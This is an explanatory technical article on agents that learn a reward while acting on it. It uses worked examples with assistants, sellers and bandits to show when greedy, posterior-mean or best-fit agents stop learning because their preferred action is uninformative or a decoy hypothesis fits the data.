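# Learning a reward while acting on it: when an agent's own behaviour yields data that cannot tell reward hypotheses apart

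## What does it mean to learn a reward while acting on it?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can work out what it ought to value from people's behaviour and responses. Ordinarily, a designer supplies a reward function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns a high total. For many real tasks, nobody manages to write this function well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes the alternative of inferring the reward from data, such as expert demonstrations or people's preferences between two courses of behaviour.

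Some systems gather all their data before they act. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) distinguishes this offline setting from an online one, in which the agent acts, people label some of what it did, and the reward estimate changes while the agent is still learning how to behave. In the online setting, the reward estimate affects the agent's behaviour, which affects the next batch of evidence.

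In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant of this sort for Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The assistant helps a person build a house, but only the person can see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. In one episode the assistant built the walls too tall. The person broke off one block, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which two players share one reward that only the human knows at the start.

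Suppose an assistant writes up a stack of documents for the same user every morning. The user wants either a brief write-up or a full one, and the assistant does not know which. Each possibility is a reward hypothesis, a candidate account of what the agent should value that also predicts the feedback each action will get. A reward learner is an agent that holds several such hypotheses and updates them based on feedback. Its belief is the set of probabilities it currently assigns to them.

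Bayes' rule governs the updating: multiply each hypothesis's probability by the chance it gave to what actually happened, then rescale so that the results add up to one. Say the assistant starts at 50–50, and the user's request has a wording that people who want brevity use 30% of the time and people who want the full treatment use 20% of the time. The belief in "brief" becomes

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6.

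Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, run the same calculation for a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct and updates after each customer buys or declines. Nobody can list all the hypotheses for an open-ended request, so Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have a language model propose a few candidate intentions and weight each one by how well it fits the conversation so far.

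The assistant can produce three kinds of draft, with these rewards:

| Draft | If the user wants it brief | If the user wants it full |
|---|---|---|
| Half-page summary | 10 | 0 |
| Ten-page report | 0 | 10 |
| Three-page digest | 7 | 7 |

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may be in, including every state of its beliefs. "Always send the digest" is a policy. Regret is the total reward a policy loses over time compared with always acting best. The digest loses 3 points a day whichever hypothesis is true, so after 100 days the regret is 300. Harrison and colleagues measure regret in periods of ideal profit lost relative to a clairvoyant who knows the truth. By that measure, the digest policy loses 30 days' worth in 100 days. The theory focuses on how regret grows. If it keeps growing in proportion to time, the agent never stops losing reward through ignorance.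 Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, define failure as regret that grows this way.

### Where the evidence comes from

People reveal what they want in many ways. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, interpret nearly all of them as choices from a set of options, with better options exponentially more likely. Pushing a robot aside is such a choice, and so is switching it off, since the person could have left it running. A row of shoes by the front door is also evidence, because somebody lined them up. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses six types of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations. For an agent that acts while it learns, the important difference between types is who decides what the evidence will be about, and four kinds of feedback are enough to capture it.

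One kind of feedback is a score for only the action the agent took, as when the user gives the digest a 7 or the customer buys at the price on offer. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the assistant sees the reward for what it and the human did, and cannot reconstruct what a different action would have earned. This is usually called bandit feedback, after the gambler at a row of slot machines who sees only the payout of the lever just pulled.

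Another is a comparison of two of the agent's own outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, relies on such comparisons. In the loop that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes, the model generates candidate answers, people say which of two they prefer, a second network learns to predict those preferences, and its predictions guide the model's training.

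Whether feedback comes as scores or comparisons, the agent's own behaviour determines what data it gets. An assistant that has stopped writing ten-page reports receives no scores for them, and nobody compares them with anything else. It may collect data for years without learning more about ten-page reports, unless something it does try also provides information about them.

Data from a person's behaviour are different because the person, rather than the agent, produces them. In the running example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot are building one of two Tetris shapes, and the robot revises its belief after each move the human makes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a person gives an order in every round, and the robot hears it before deciding whether to follow it, so the robot learns from the order even if it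 ignores it. Corrections don't fit neatly into either category. The Minecraft player supplied the correction, but only because the assistant had built a wall that the player could correct.

The last kind is the answer to a question. An assistant can ask whether the user would like ten pages without writing them, so questions can provide information about actions the agent doesn't intend to take. They take the user time to read and answer, and somebody has to choose which ones to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats choosing which comparisons to give to which annotators as an experimental design problem.

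### Turning comparisons into numbers

A comparison yields only a winner, and a reward learner needs a way to get from winners to rewards. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

If A has reward 2 and B has reward 1, the difference is 1 and people choose A about 73% of the time. They choose A 50% of the time if the rewards are equal, and about 95% of the time if A's reward is higher by 3. The model can also be used to infer rewards from choices. If 73 people in 100 choose A, the best estimate is that A's reward is higher by about 1. The model also gives the probabilities used in Bayes' rule. Suppose one hypothesis says A's reward is higher by 1, another says B's is higher by 1, and the agent starts by giving each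 a probability of 0.5. After one person chooses A, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.73.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so no number of votes can distinguish rewards of 102 and 101 from rewards of 2 and 1. It also takes many votes to tell a lead of 5 from a lead of 6, because they predict win rates of 99.3% and 99.8%. The survey notes that comparisons with nearly certain outcomes contribute little information.

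The model is an idealisation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* objects that real preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can be circular. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce their preferences. This is a serious objection to RLHF, but it is separate from the problem of an agent's own behaviour limiting its evidence, which can arise even when people answer exactly as the model predicts.

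### Three ways to act on the current estimate

"Do what looks best on current information" sounds like a single instruction. Return to the assistant with its belief of 0.6 in "brief".

The agent could maximise reward averaged over its beliefs. The summary then has an expected reward of 6, the report 4 and the digest 7, so the agent sends the digest. This is a posterior-mean agent, where "posterior" is the statistical term for a belief updated on the data. Harrison and colleagues' myopic seller sets prices this way.

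It could instead be a best-fit agent, which picks the hypothesis that best fits the data and acts as if that hypothesis were true. "Brief" fits the request better, so it sends the summary. The greedy algorithm of Slivkins and colleagues fits a reward function to past rewards by least squares and then takes the best action under that function. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, study the same estimate-then-optimise routine in control problems. Standard RLHF is also close to this, since it usually fits one reward model and then optimises against it. Laidlaw and colleagues criticise such training for not encouraging a model to stay uncertain about the user's goal or to ask about it.

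The assistant could instead plan ahead and count the value of information, which is the reward it expects to gain later from what it learns now. Suppose a question bothers the user enough to take 1 point off the reward. The assistant asks, learns which draft the user wants, and earns 10 points, for a net reward of 9. Asking is better than the digest as long as the question takes off less than 3 points.

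The same belief and table of rewards therefore lead to three different actions, and the choice of action affects what the agent learns. If the user replies each morning with an exact score, the digest earns 7 under either hypothesis, so the posterior-mean agent's belief stays at 0.6 and it sends the digest again the next day. The best-fit agent gets a 10 or a 0 on the first morning, which reveals which hypothesis is true. If it guessed wrong, it earns 10 points less that morning than it would have with the right guess. Other rewards would reverse the result, so this example doesn't show that best-fit agents are better in general.

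Posterior-mean and best-fit agents are both greedy, because they always take the action that looks best on the current estimate and put no value on information. Economists call such agents myopic, and control theorists call them certainty-equivalent. They only exploit what they know and don't explore, which would mean accepting a possibly worse action in order to find something out. Building a greedy agent can still be reasonable, since, as Slivkins and colleagues point out, exploration burdens today's user mainly for the benefit of later ones and complicates the engineering. Sometimes nobody can order exploration. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who read the reviews, buy once and leave a review. Each customer sensibly buys what looks best, and together they behave like a greedy algorithm.

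Greedy behaviour can even be optimal. In the main model of Milli and colleagues, rounds are independent and the person's orders don't depend on what the robot does, so no action yields extra information. The greedy robot that uses the posterior mean is therefore optimal, and planning ahead would not improve it. A greedy robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, a best-fit agent, will follow the person's first order as long as some plausible reward would make that order the best choice (given a suitable cap on the size of the estimate). The posterior-mean robot might not follow it, because its prior belief may outweigh a single order.

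When an agent's actions affect what it learns, it should ideally plan ahead, but exact planning is intractable in all but small problems. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues therefore look only one step ahead. Their assistant asks a question only when the expected gain, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting at once. On a household-planning benchmark, it satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a wrong answer, the same calculation often favoured answering straight away, because the correction would provide the information anyway. In Minecraft, a simulated human helped by an assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm placed and broke about 200 blocks, no fewer than when working alone. The method of Laidlaw and colleagues,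 which adds a search over possible continuations, reduced that to 158.

### The question

The assistant that sends the digest every morning faces what the pricing literature calls confounding. Its preferred action draws the same feedback under every hypothesis it still holds, so taking that action cannot help it tell them apart, even though they disagree about what is best. This differs from the better-known meaning in the study of cause and effect, where a confounder is an outside factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect.

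Whether acting on the current estimate leaves an agent permanently unsure of its reward, or wrong about it, depends on which of the three agents is acting and where its feedback comes from. A robot that overhears orders can learn while doing nothing useful, while an assistant that receives only scores for its own drafts may not learn at all. The answer also depends on how the hypotheses are related. Slivkins and colleagues mention the case of two options whose average rewards add up to a known total. Trying either option reveals the average reward of both, so the greedy algorithm succeeds. An agent can also remain unsure of its reward without harm. Skalse and colleagues observe that some ambiguity survives even unlimited data, but that it does no damage if every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour. If both of the user's possible wishes had called for the digest, the assistant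 could have stayed at 0.6 forever and lost nothing.

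## How can the action that looks best teach the agent nothing?

The digest assistant learned nothing because its user replied with an exact score, which was 7 under either hypothesis. Real feedback is noisier, since people approve of the same answer on some days and not on others. An example with three options shows why even a long record of approvals may not settle which hypothesis is right.

### Three options, two hypotheses

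An assistant can handle a recurring request in three ways, A, B and C. After each answer the user either approves, which counts as a reward of 1, or doesn't, which counts as 0. The assistant has used A for years and knows that it wins approval 60% of the time. It is unsure about B and C, and holds two hypotheses:

| Option | Chance of approval under hypothesis 1 | Chance of approval under hypothesis 2 | Average at even belief |
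|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

A posterior-mean agent that starts at 50–50 picks A, because an expected approval rate of 0.6 beats one of 0.55. If the user approves, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by 0.6, and rescaling brings both back to 0.5. If the user doesn't approve, the rule multiplies both by 0.4, with the same result. The agent therefore keeps picking A, and after a thousand rounds its belief hasn't changed. One of the other two options would have won approval 90% of the time, so the agent loses an average of 0.3 approvals a round, or about 300 in total.

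*Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) gives the general definition. An action is uninformative if every hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to its possible outcomes. A belief is called critical if the action with the highest expected immediate reward at that belief is uninformative. An even belief is critical here, and the agent faces confounding.

The agent calculates expected rewards correctly but ignores the value of what it would learn from trying B. Trying B for one round lowers its expected reward by 0.05. An approval would raise its belief in hypothesis 1 to 0.82, and a refusal would lower it to 0.11. If the agent then picked whichever option looked best, its expected reward in the following round would be 0.795, compared with 0.6 if it had stayed with A. That gain of 0.195 is almost four times the expected reward it gave up by trying B.

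The agent can also get stuck when its starting belief is only close to 50–50. Let q be its belief in hypothesis 1. The average for B is 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.7q, and the average for C is 0.9 − 0.7q. A beats B when q is below 4/7, and beats C when q is above 3/7. At every belief between 3/7 and 4/7 (roughly 0.43 to 0.57), the agent picks A and its belief does not change.

An agent whose belief starts outside this interval learns at first, but its belief can later move inside it. At a belief of 0.6, B looks best, with an average of 0.62. If the user approves, the belief rises to 0.87. If the user then refuses the next B, the belief drops to 0.46, and the agent picks A from that day on. When hypothesis 1 is true, B is the best option, but this sequence still has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%.

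The trap requires A to be fairly good. If A won approval only half the time, either B or C would look better at every belief, and the agent would keep learning. The trap also depends on how the agent treats its uncertainty. A best-fit agent never picks A, because A is not the best option under either hypothesis, so it tries B or C and learns from the result. (It can still be trapped by a decoy, a false hypothesis under which an inferior action looks best and earns exactly the predicted reward.) Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts on it, avoids A for the same reason. But in problems where actions also change the agent's situation, *Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (2023) warns that uninformative combinations of situation and action can stall belief updates under Thompson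 sampling.

### Does the match have to be exact?

Learning stops permanently only when the chances for A are exactly equal under both hypotheses, like the 0.6 in both columns. Two hypotheses that disagree widely about B and C are unlikely to agree exactly about A, but a near match can still delay learning for a long time. If the chances were 0.61 and 0.59, each response to A would shift the belief a little, and an agent starting at 50–50 would leave the interval after about 50 rounds on average. With 0.601 and 0.599 it would take about 5,000 rounds, because cutting the gap to a tenth multiplies the wait by a hundred.

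Loertscher and McLennan count how many equalities between probabilities must hold for an action to teach the agent nothing. With two hypotheses and two possible outcomes, one equality is enough. If the user gave ratings from one to five stars, four probabilities would have to be the same under both hypotheses. In general the number is (hypotheses − 1) × (outcomes − 1), so by this count richer feedback makes an uninformative action much less likely.

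The match need not be a coincidence. Loertscher and McLennan point out that if an agent has had to repeat one action for a long time, perhaps because the law required it, the data will have eliminated every hypothesis that doesn't fit the record of that action, so the remaining hypotheses agree about it. Keskin and Zeevi (2014) study a commercial version in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*. A bank that has charged the same interest rate for years knows how customers respond to that rate but may know little about how they would respond to another. The familiar rate is then the only uninformative one. In a simulation, a greedy seller in this position lost revenue in proportion to time.

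The example is less contrived than it looks, because the assistant with its habitual answer A is in much the same position. Years of use have settled its estimate for A, so only B and C remain uncertain.

### The seller who stops learning

Economists and management scientists worked out this theory for prices. In a linear example from Harrison and colleagues, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p if demand is steep and 0.8 − 0.3p if it is flat. The best price is 0.78 under the steep model and 1.33 under the flat one. At a price of 1, both models predict a sale half the time, so a seller who charges that price learns nothing about which model is right.

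If q is the probability the seller assigns to the flat model, a posterior-mean seller charges (1.4 − 0.6q) / (1.8 − 1.2q). This price rises from 0.78 at q = 0 to 1.33 at q = 1, and equals 1 when q is 2/3. A seller with that belief learns nothing from charging 1, so its belief stays the same and it charges 1 again. It loses about 8% of the best achievable revenue if demand is steep, and 6% if it is flat.

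The loss per customer is modest, but it continues indefinitely. In simulations by Harrison and colleagues, sellers who started at 50–50 had lost an average of about 27 periods' worth of ideal profit after 500 customers, and the total was still growing linearly.

### Why beliefs settle, and why they can settle there

In the three-option example, an agent can stop learning at any belief in an interval, but the seller stops only at a belief of exactly 2/3. Harrison and colleagues prove that the seller's beliefs end up there with positive probability, even though it is a single point.

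A Bayesian agent's belief always settles at some value eventually. The agent cannot expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it should already have changed that belief. For example, when the agent tries B at even belief, it expects an approval with probability 0.55, which would take its belief to 0.82, and a refusal with probability 0.45, which would take it to 0.11. Weighted by their probabilities, the unrounded values average exactly 0.5, the belief the agent started with. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

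The agent's belief is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, so by the martingale convergence theorem it approaches a limit with probability 1. If the belief starts at 0.5, the expected squares of all its future changes add up to at most 0.25. The agent can therefore expect at most 25 changes of 0.1 or more, however long it runs.

When the price varies smoothly with the seller's belief, as it does here, the belief can settle only at certainty about the true model or at a point where the seller's chosen price is uninformative. If the belief approached 0.4, for example, the price would stay away from 1, sales would continue to favour one model over the other, and the belief would have to move away from 0.4. The seller will not become certain of the false model if its initial beliefs gave the true one some chance.

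The seller's belief also moves in smaller steps as it nears 2/3. At a belief of 0.5, the seller charges 0.92, and a customer who leaves without buying raises its belief by 0.028. At 0.65, it charges 0.99, and the same event raises its belief by only 0.0027. Both steps cover about a sixth of the remaining distance. The belief keeps approaching 2/3 and, in the linear case, never passes it.

This barrier lets us calculate how often the seller gets stuck. The seller's belief starts at 0.5 and can only end at 0 or 2/3. Because the belief is a martingale, its expected final value must also be 0.5, so it has a three-in-four chance of ending at 2/3, where the seller is stuck. If demand is flat, the seller always gets stuck, because its belief would have to pass 2/3 to reach the truth. If demand is steep, the seller gets stuck half the time.

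Loertscher and McLennan show that the belief can converge to the critical belief even without a barrier. Suppose each observation is equally likely to halve the distance to the critical belief or increase it by half. One move of each kind multiplies the distance by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. Moves towards the critical belief slow learning down and moves away speed it up, which produces what they call a "stochastic ratchet effect". If the logarithm of the distance falls on average, whichever side the belief approaches from, a belief that starts close enough will probably converge. If it rises on average, the probability of convergence is zero. The argument covers any finite number of hypotheses, and they extend it to agents that plan ahead but care little about the future.

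An uninformative price does no harm if the seller never wants to charge it. Harrison and colleagues also try two S-shaped demand curves that cross at a price of 0.95. Expected revenue then has one peak at a low price and another at a high price. As the seller's belief passes 0.54, its preferred price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12, skipping 0.95. The seller finds the true model exponentially fast, and its total loss levels off at about 4 periods of ideal profit. Taking A away from the assistant would have a similar effect, because it would then switch directly between B and C.

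The difference between an interval and a point affects which fixes are possible. The seller can learn something at little cost by varying its price slightly. One fix that Harrison and colleagues test forbids prices within 0.2 of the crossing, and the loss then stays at about 7 periods whether the seller meets 1,000 customers or 10,000. In another, the seller charges a test price whenever its belief comes close to 2/3. With well-chosen settings, the loss was only about 4 periods over 2,000 customers. The assistant has no action slightly different from A to try, so it has to switch to B or C outright, which lowers its expected reward by 0.05 at even belief.

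The closest published example to the three-option one is in *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017). A seller chooses between a low, a middle and a high price. Both of its hypotheses predict the same profit at the middle price, which looks best whenever the seller's belief is between 1/4 and 3/4. A greedy seller ends up charging the middle price forever. But neither hypothesis is true in this example, and the middle price is in fact the best of the three, so the seller loses nothing when it stops learning.

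### When the estimate itself gets stuck

Keskin and Zeevi show that an agent can also get stuck when it considers every possible value of an unknown number and acts on the best fit, instead of averaging over two hypotheses as the earlier agents did. Their agent chooses a setting x and sees a response equal to θx plus random noise, where θ is the unknown sensitivity. After each round it re-estimates θ by least squares from all its data, and in their example it then sets x to the estimate minus 1.

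If the estimate ever equals 1, the agent chooses x = 0. The response is then pure noise, whatever θ is, so the estimate stays at 1 and the agent keeps choosing x = 0. In 20% of 2,000 simulated runs with a true value of 2.5, the estimate settled on 1. Those runs were still at 1 when Keskin and Zeevi extended the simulation from 10,000 rounds to 30,000.

The fixed point attracts estimates for the same reason that 2/3 attracts the seller's belief. A run of unlucky noise pushes the estimate towards 1, so the agent chooses a setting near 0. There the noise is much larger than the effect of θ, so new data hardly change the estimate and the agent keeps choosing settings near 0. Keskin and Zeevi measure the information collected as the sum of the squares of all the settings used. If this sum grows without limit, the estimate converges to the true value. Otherwise the sum levels off and the estimate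 settles on 1.

Researchers knew before Keskin and Zeevi's example that greedy estimation can fail in this way. In 1976, Anderson and Taylor argued from simulations that repeated least squares was a reliable way to stabilise, for instance, a patient's response to a drug. Keskin and Zeevi credit Lai and Robbins's *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control* (1982) with the first counterexample, in which the settings can converge to the edge of the permitted range. The limits on the range might have caused that failure, but in Keskin and Zeevi's example the settings have no limits and the agent still gets stuck.

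They then examine how the agent might avoid getting stuck. It can do so by varying its settings enough that their squared distances from the uninformative setting add up in proportion to time. Less variation can be enough in pricing, where Keskin and Zeevi's paper shows that the sum of squared deviations from the average price need only grow like the square root of time. If the seller otherwise stays close to the greedy price, its regret then grows only slightly faster than the lowest rate any policy can achieve.

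A changing world does not have the same effect as changing settings. When Keskin and Zeevi let θ cycle slowly between 2.5 and 4.5, in 20% of runs the estimate still settled on 1. At x = 0, θ is multiplied by zero, so the agent can't detect that it is changing. When θ wandered at random, the estimate settled on 1 in about 45% of runs. Only a steady drift away from 1 helped, because it strengthened the signal over time, and the estimate then kept track of θ in more than 96% of runs.

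More surprisingly, the agent can avoid the problem by forgetting old data. In the modified method, it holds one setting for a block of rounds, then makes a new estimate from that block alone. The closer the setting is to 0, the longer the block, so every estimate uses a reasonable amount of information. Old data no longer keep the estimate from changing, and the probability of settling on 1 falls to zero even though the agent never deliberately experiments. In the example with a true value of 2.5, over 95% of runs came within 5% of the truth.

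Discarding old data wouldn't help the assistant that always picks A. It works for Keskin and Zeevi because the setting is practically never exactly 0, so a long enough block always contains some information. But a block of A contains none, however long it is. Discarding the data would also return the assistant's belief to 50–50, which is inside the trap.

### From prices to rewards

Most of this applies directly to reward learning, including the proof that beliefs settle. If we replaced "approval" with "sale" in the three-option example, the assistant would become a seller with three products, and the numbers would stay the same.

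The example assumes, however, that the agent knows its objective, which sellers can take for granted and reward learners can't. A seller's revenue is the price times the chance of a sale, so if two demand models predict the same sales at a price of 1, they also predict the same revenue. A seller stuck at that price knows that it earns 0.5 per customer on average. It just doesn't know what it could earn at other prices. The example treats approval the same way, as if it were what the assistant should value.

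A reward learner is unsure of the objective, and approval is only evidence about it. An action can have the same expected feedback under two hypotheses but a different value under each. Suppose users approve of A 60% of the time under both hypotheses, but its real value to them is 0.8 under hypothesis 1 and 0.4 under hypothesis 2, while B and C are worth exactly their approval rates. If the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely, the average value of A is still 0.6, so the agent still picks it and still learns nothing. It now loses 0.1 a round if hypothesis 1 is true and 0.5 if hypothesis 2 is true, and the approval record looks the same in both cases.

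For a seller, the demand curve determines both what an action reveals and how attractive it is. A reward learner has to consider these separately, because predicted feedback determines whether an action is informative, while predicted reward determines whether the agent chooses it. A seller who suspects that it is stuck can try another price and count the sales, but a reward learner cannot tell two hypotheses apart by trying other actions if both predict the same feedback for every action available.

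## Exactly when does an agent that never experiments get stuck?

Each trap so far depended on particular numbers. Slivkins and colleagues found a general test for the best-fit agent.

In the basic setting, the agent has a fixed list of actions and a finite list of reward hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis gives an average reward for every action and has a single best action. The agent starts with some warm-up data: rewards from actions it didn't choose. In every later round, it finds the hypothesis with the smallest total squared error, takes the best action under that hypothesis and sees a noisy reward. The agent fails if its regret grows in proportion to time and succeeds if its regret grows more slowly.

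### A trap with two options

Suppose an assistant can answer a request in two ways, and the user approves or doesn't, as before.

| Option | Chance of approval under hypothesis 1 | Chance of approval under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Suppose hypothesis 1 is true, so B is the better option, and the warm-up data consist of one response to each option. The response to A doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses, because both predict 0.6. Hypothesis 1 fits better if the user approves of B, but 10% of the time the user refuses B, so hypothesis 2 fits better and the agent picks A. Every further response to A adds the same squared error to both hypotheses, so hypothesis 2 continues to fit better and the agent picks A forever, getting an average of 0.3 fewer approvals per round than it would by picking B.

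The agent can still get stuck after an initial approval. It keeps choosing B only while B's average stays above 0.6, the midpoint between 0.3 and 0.9. If a refusal follows the first approval, the average falls to 0.5 and the agent chooses A from then on. The sequences that leave the agent stuck on A have a total probability of about one in five.

If hypothesis 2 is true, the user approves of the first B 30% of the time, and the agent then wrongly adopts hypothesis 1 and keeps choosing B. Because the user refuses B most of the time, the agent switches to A, the right choice, after about two more rounds on average. It still can't be certain that hypothesis 2 is true, and choosing A gives it no further evidence, but it loses no reward by staying uncertain. The agent loses reward indefinitely only if hypothesis 1 is true.

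### Decoys

Hypothesis 2 is a decoy for hypothesis 1 because, if hypothesis 1 is true, an agent that believes hypothesis 2 takes action A and earns exactly the 0.6 it expects, although action B would earn 0.9. Hypothesis 1 is not a decoy for hypothesis 2 because, if hypothesis 2 is true, an agent that believes hypothesis 1 takes action B and earns 0.3 instead of the 0.9 it expects.

We can also define a self-identifiable problem as one where learning any inferior action's true average reward exactly would be enough to show that the action is inferior. When hypothesis 1 is true, A is the inferior action, but learning that it earns 0.6 does not rule out that A is best. When hypothesis 2 is true, learning that B earns 0.3 is enough to show that B is inferior.

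A problem is self-identifiable exactly when the true hypothesis has no decoy. If knowing an inferior action's reward isn't enough to show that the action is inferior, some other hypothesis must predict the same reward for that action and imply that it is the best one, which makes that hypothesis a decoy. Conversely, if there is a decoy, knowing the reward of its best action can't show that the action is inferior, because the decoy remains possible.

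It is easy to mistake which hypothesis has the decoy. On a conference poster, Slivkins and colleagues give an example in which two options earn either (2, 1) or (2, 3), and say the problem is not self-identifiable when (2, 1) is true. But by their own definition, the decoy arises when (2, 3) is true. If (2, 1) is true, the inferior option earns 1, which rules out (2, 3).

### What the theorem guarantees

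If there is no decoy, Slivkins and colleagues prove that the agent succeeds with any warm-up data. With K actions, its expected regret after t rounds is at most

T₀ + (K/Γ)² × O(log t).

T₀ is the number of warm-up rounds. Γ (gamma) is the smallest nonzero difference between the rewards that the true hypothesis and any other hypothesis predict for the same action. O(log t) is a term that grows no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of t, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles that part of the bound.

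The proof shows that the agent can't keep taking an inferior action. After enough trials, the action's average observed reward is very probably within Γ/2 of its true mean. Any hypothesis that is wrong about this action is wrong by at least Γ, so it misses the observed average by at least Γ/2. Over many trials, these misses add up to more than the true hypothesis's total error from noise across all actions. The best-fitting hypothesis must therefore be right about this action. Because the problem is self-identifiable, the action can't be best under that hypothesis, so the agent doesn't take it.

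If a decoy exists and the warm-up data contain one sample of each action, the agent has a positive probability of taking the decoy's best action in every later round. Its expected regret is at least that probability times the reward lost per round times the number of rounds.

Two things must happen for the agent to get stuck in the way the proof describes. The warm-up samples of the other actions must land close to the decoy's predictions, which is always possible because the rewards are noisy. The running average for the decoy's best action must also stay close to its true value, which the decoy predicts correctly. The decoy then fits best in every round. These two events involve different actions, so they are independent. Each has a positive probability, so the probability that both happen is also positive.

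That product may be tiny. The theorem guarantees only a probability of at least e^(−O(K/Γ²)), with Γ now measured from the decoy to the other hypotheses. With ten actions and a Γ of 0.1, the exponent is −1,000 times some constant, and a probability that small would never matter in practice. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. But the bound has to hold for every possible structure, and the true probability can be far higher, as in the two-option example.

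When the rewards of two options are unrelated, Banihashem and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee that a greedy agent will sometimes miss the better one. If the options are close enough in quality, the minimum probability of failure falls only as one over the square root of the number of initial samples, so quadrupling the initial data only halves it. This is much slower than the exponential fall in the chance that all the better option's initial samples are zeros, which is the most obvious way to miss it. The agent also loses less reward per round when the options are close. In the two-option example, the hypotheses are far apart, so extra data help more. Ten warm-up samples of B instead of one would cut the chance of getting stuck from about 20% to roughly 1%.

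### Why the compromise traps only one kind of agent

The earlier three-option example, in which A is the safe compromise between B and C, has no decoy. If hypothesis 1 is true, the inferior options are A and C. No hypothesis ranks A first, so learning its reward can't make it look best. Learning C's reward would rule out hypothesis 2, because C earns 0.2 and hypothesis 2 predicts 0.9. The same reasoning applies if hypothesis 2 is true.

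This is why a best-fit agent learns in that example. The posterior-mean agent gets stuck on A even without a decoy, so the theorem can't rule out that outcome.

In the two-option example, both kinds of agent can get stuck. If the posterior-mean agent assigns probability q to hypothesis 1, it expects a reward of 0.3 + 0.6q from B. It picks A whenever q is below one half, and then its belief never changes.

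### Overestimates get corrected, underestimates don't

Every decoy underestimates the truly best action. It predicts a lower reward for that action than for the action it ranks first. Its prediction for the first-ranked action is correct, and that action earns less than the truly best one. In the two-option example, the decoy correctly predicts 0.6 for A but predicts only 0.3 for B, which really earns 0.9.

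This explains why the agent corrects its overestimates but can get stuck on its underestimates. If it overestimates an action, it tries that action, gets less than it expected and lowers its estimate. If it underestimates an action, it may never try it, and no disappointing result leads it to reconsider. Anyone who checked the stuck assistant's predictions for the answers it actually gave would find them accurate.

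In the two-option example, a greedy agent can get stuck even when finding out the truth would lose it no reward. If hypothesis 1 is true, B both earns the most and reveals which hypothesis is correct, yet the agent can get stuck on A. If hypothesis 2 is true, checking means trying B and losing 0.3 approvals each time, and the agent does well because it soon stops trying B. Slivkins and colleagues use a pair of hypotheses with the same structure to show that the Graves-Lai coefficient, a standard measure of how much reward an algorithm must give up to confirm the truth, doesn't predict whether a greedy agent succeeds.

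### How common are decoys?

Researchers often assume a pattern that links the rewards of different actions, so that trying one provides information about others. Even with such a pattern, decoys still exist in most of the standard cases that Slivkins and colleagues examine.

In a linear bandit, an action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and the agent has to learn the weights. Suppose an assistant's drafts can be detailed or brief, and formal or informal. Detail adds 0.6 to the reward and brevity subtracts 0.6, while formality adds 0.2 and informality subtracts 0.2. The best draft is detailed and formal, and earns 0.8. A detailed, informal draft earns 0.4.

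A false hypothesis might put a weight of 0.2 on detail and −0.2 on formality. Under this hypothesis, the best draft is detailed and informal, and its predicted reward is 0.4, which is what it really earns. The hypothesis is a decoy, and an agent that adopts it may never write a formal draft again. A decoy can be built in a similar way for almost all linear bandits of the kind that Slivkins and colleagues study, by reversing the sign of the smallest weight and then adjusting the sizes of the weights until the predicted reward matches the real one.

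Lipschitz bandits assume only a limit on how quickly rewards can change from one action to another. If an inferior action has a positive reward, a false hypothesis can give that action the correct reward and make all other rewards decrease with distance from that action. This hypothesis is a decoy, and almost all Lipschitz bandits have one. Nearly every problem with quadratic rewards also has a decoy, which we can make by sliding the true reward curve sideways and lowering it until its peak touches the original curve.

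When requests vary, an agent can learn which hypothesis is true without meaning to experiment. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information about each request before it acts. Suppose one request in ten is in a language that A handles badly, so that A earns 0.2 on it under both hypotheses, while B earns 0.9 or 0.3, depending on which hypothesis is true. B is the better choice for those requests under either hypothesis, so the agent uses B and finds out which one is true. It can then apply that knowledge to the other nine requests.

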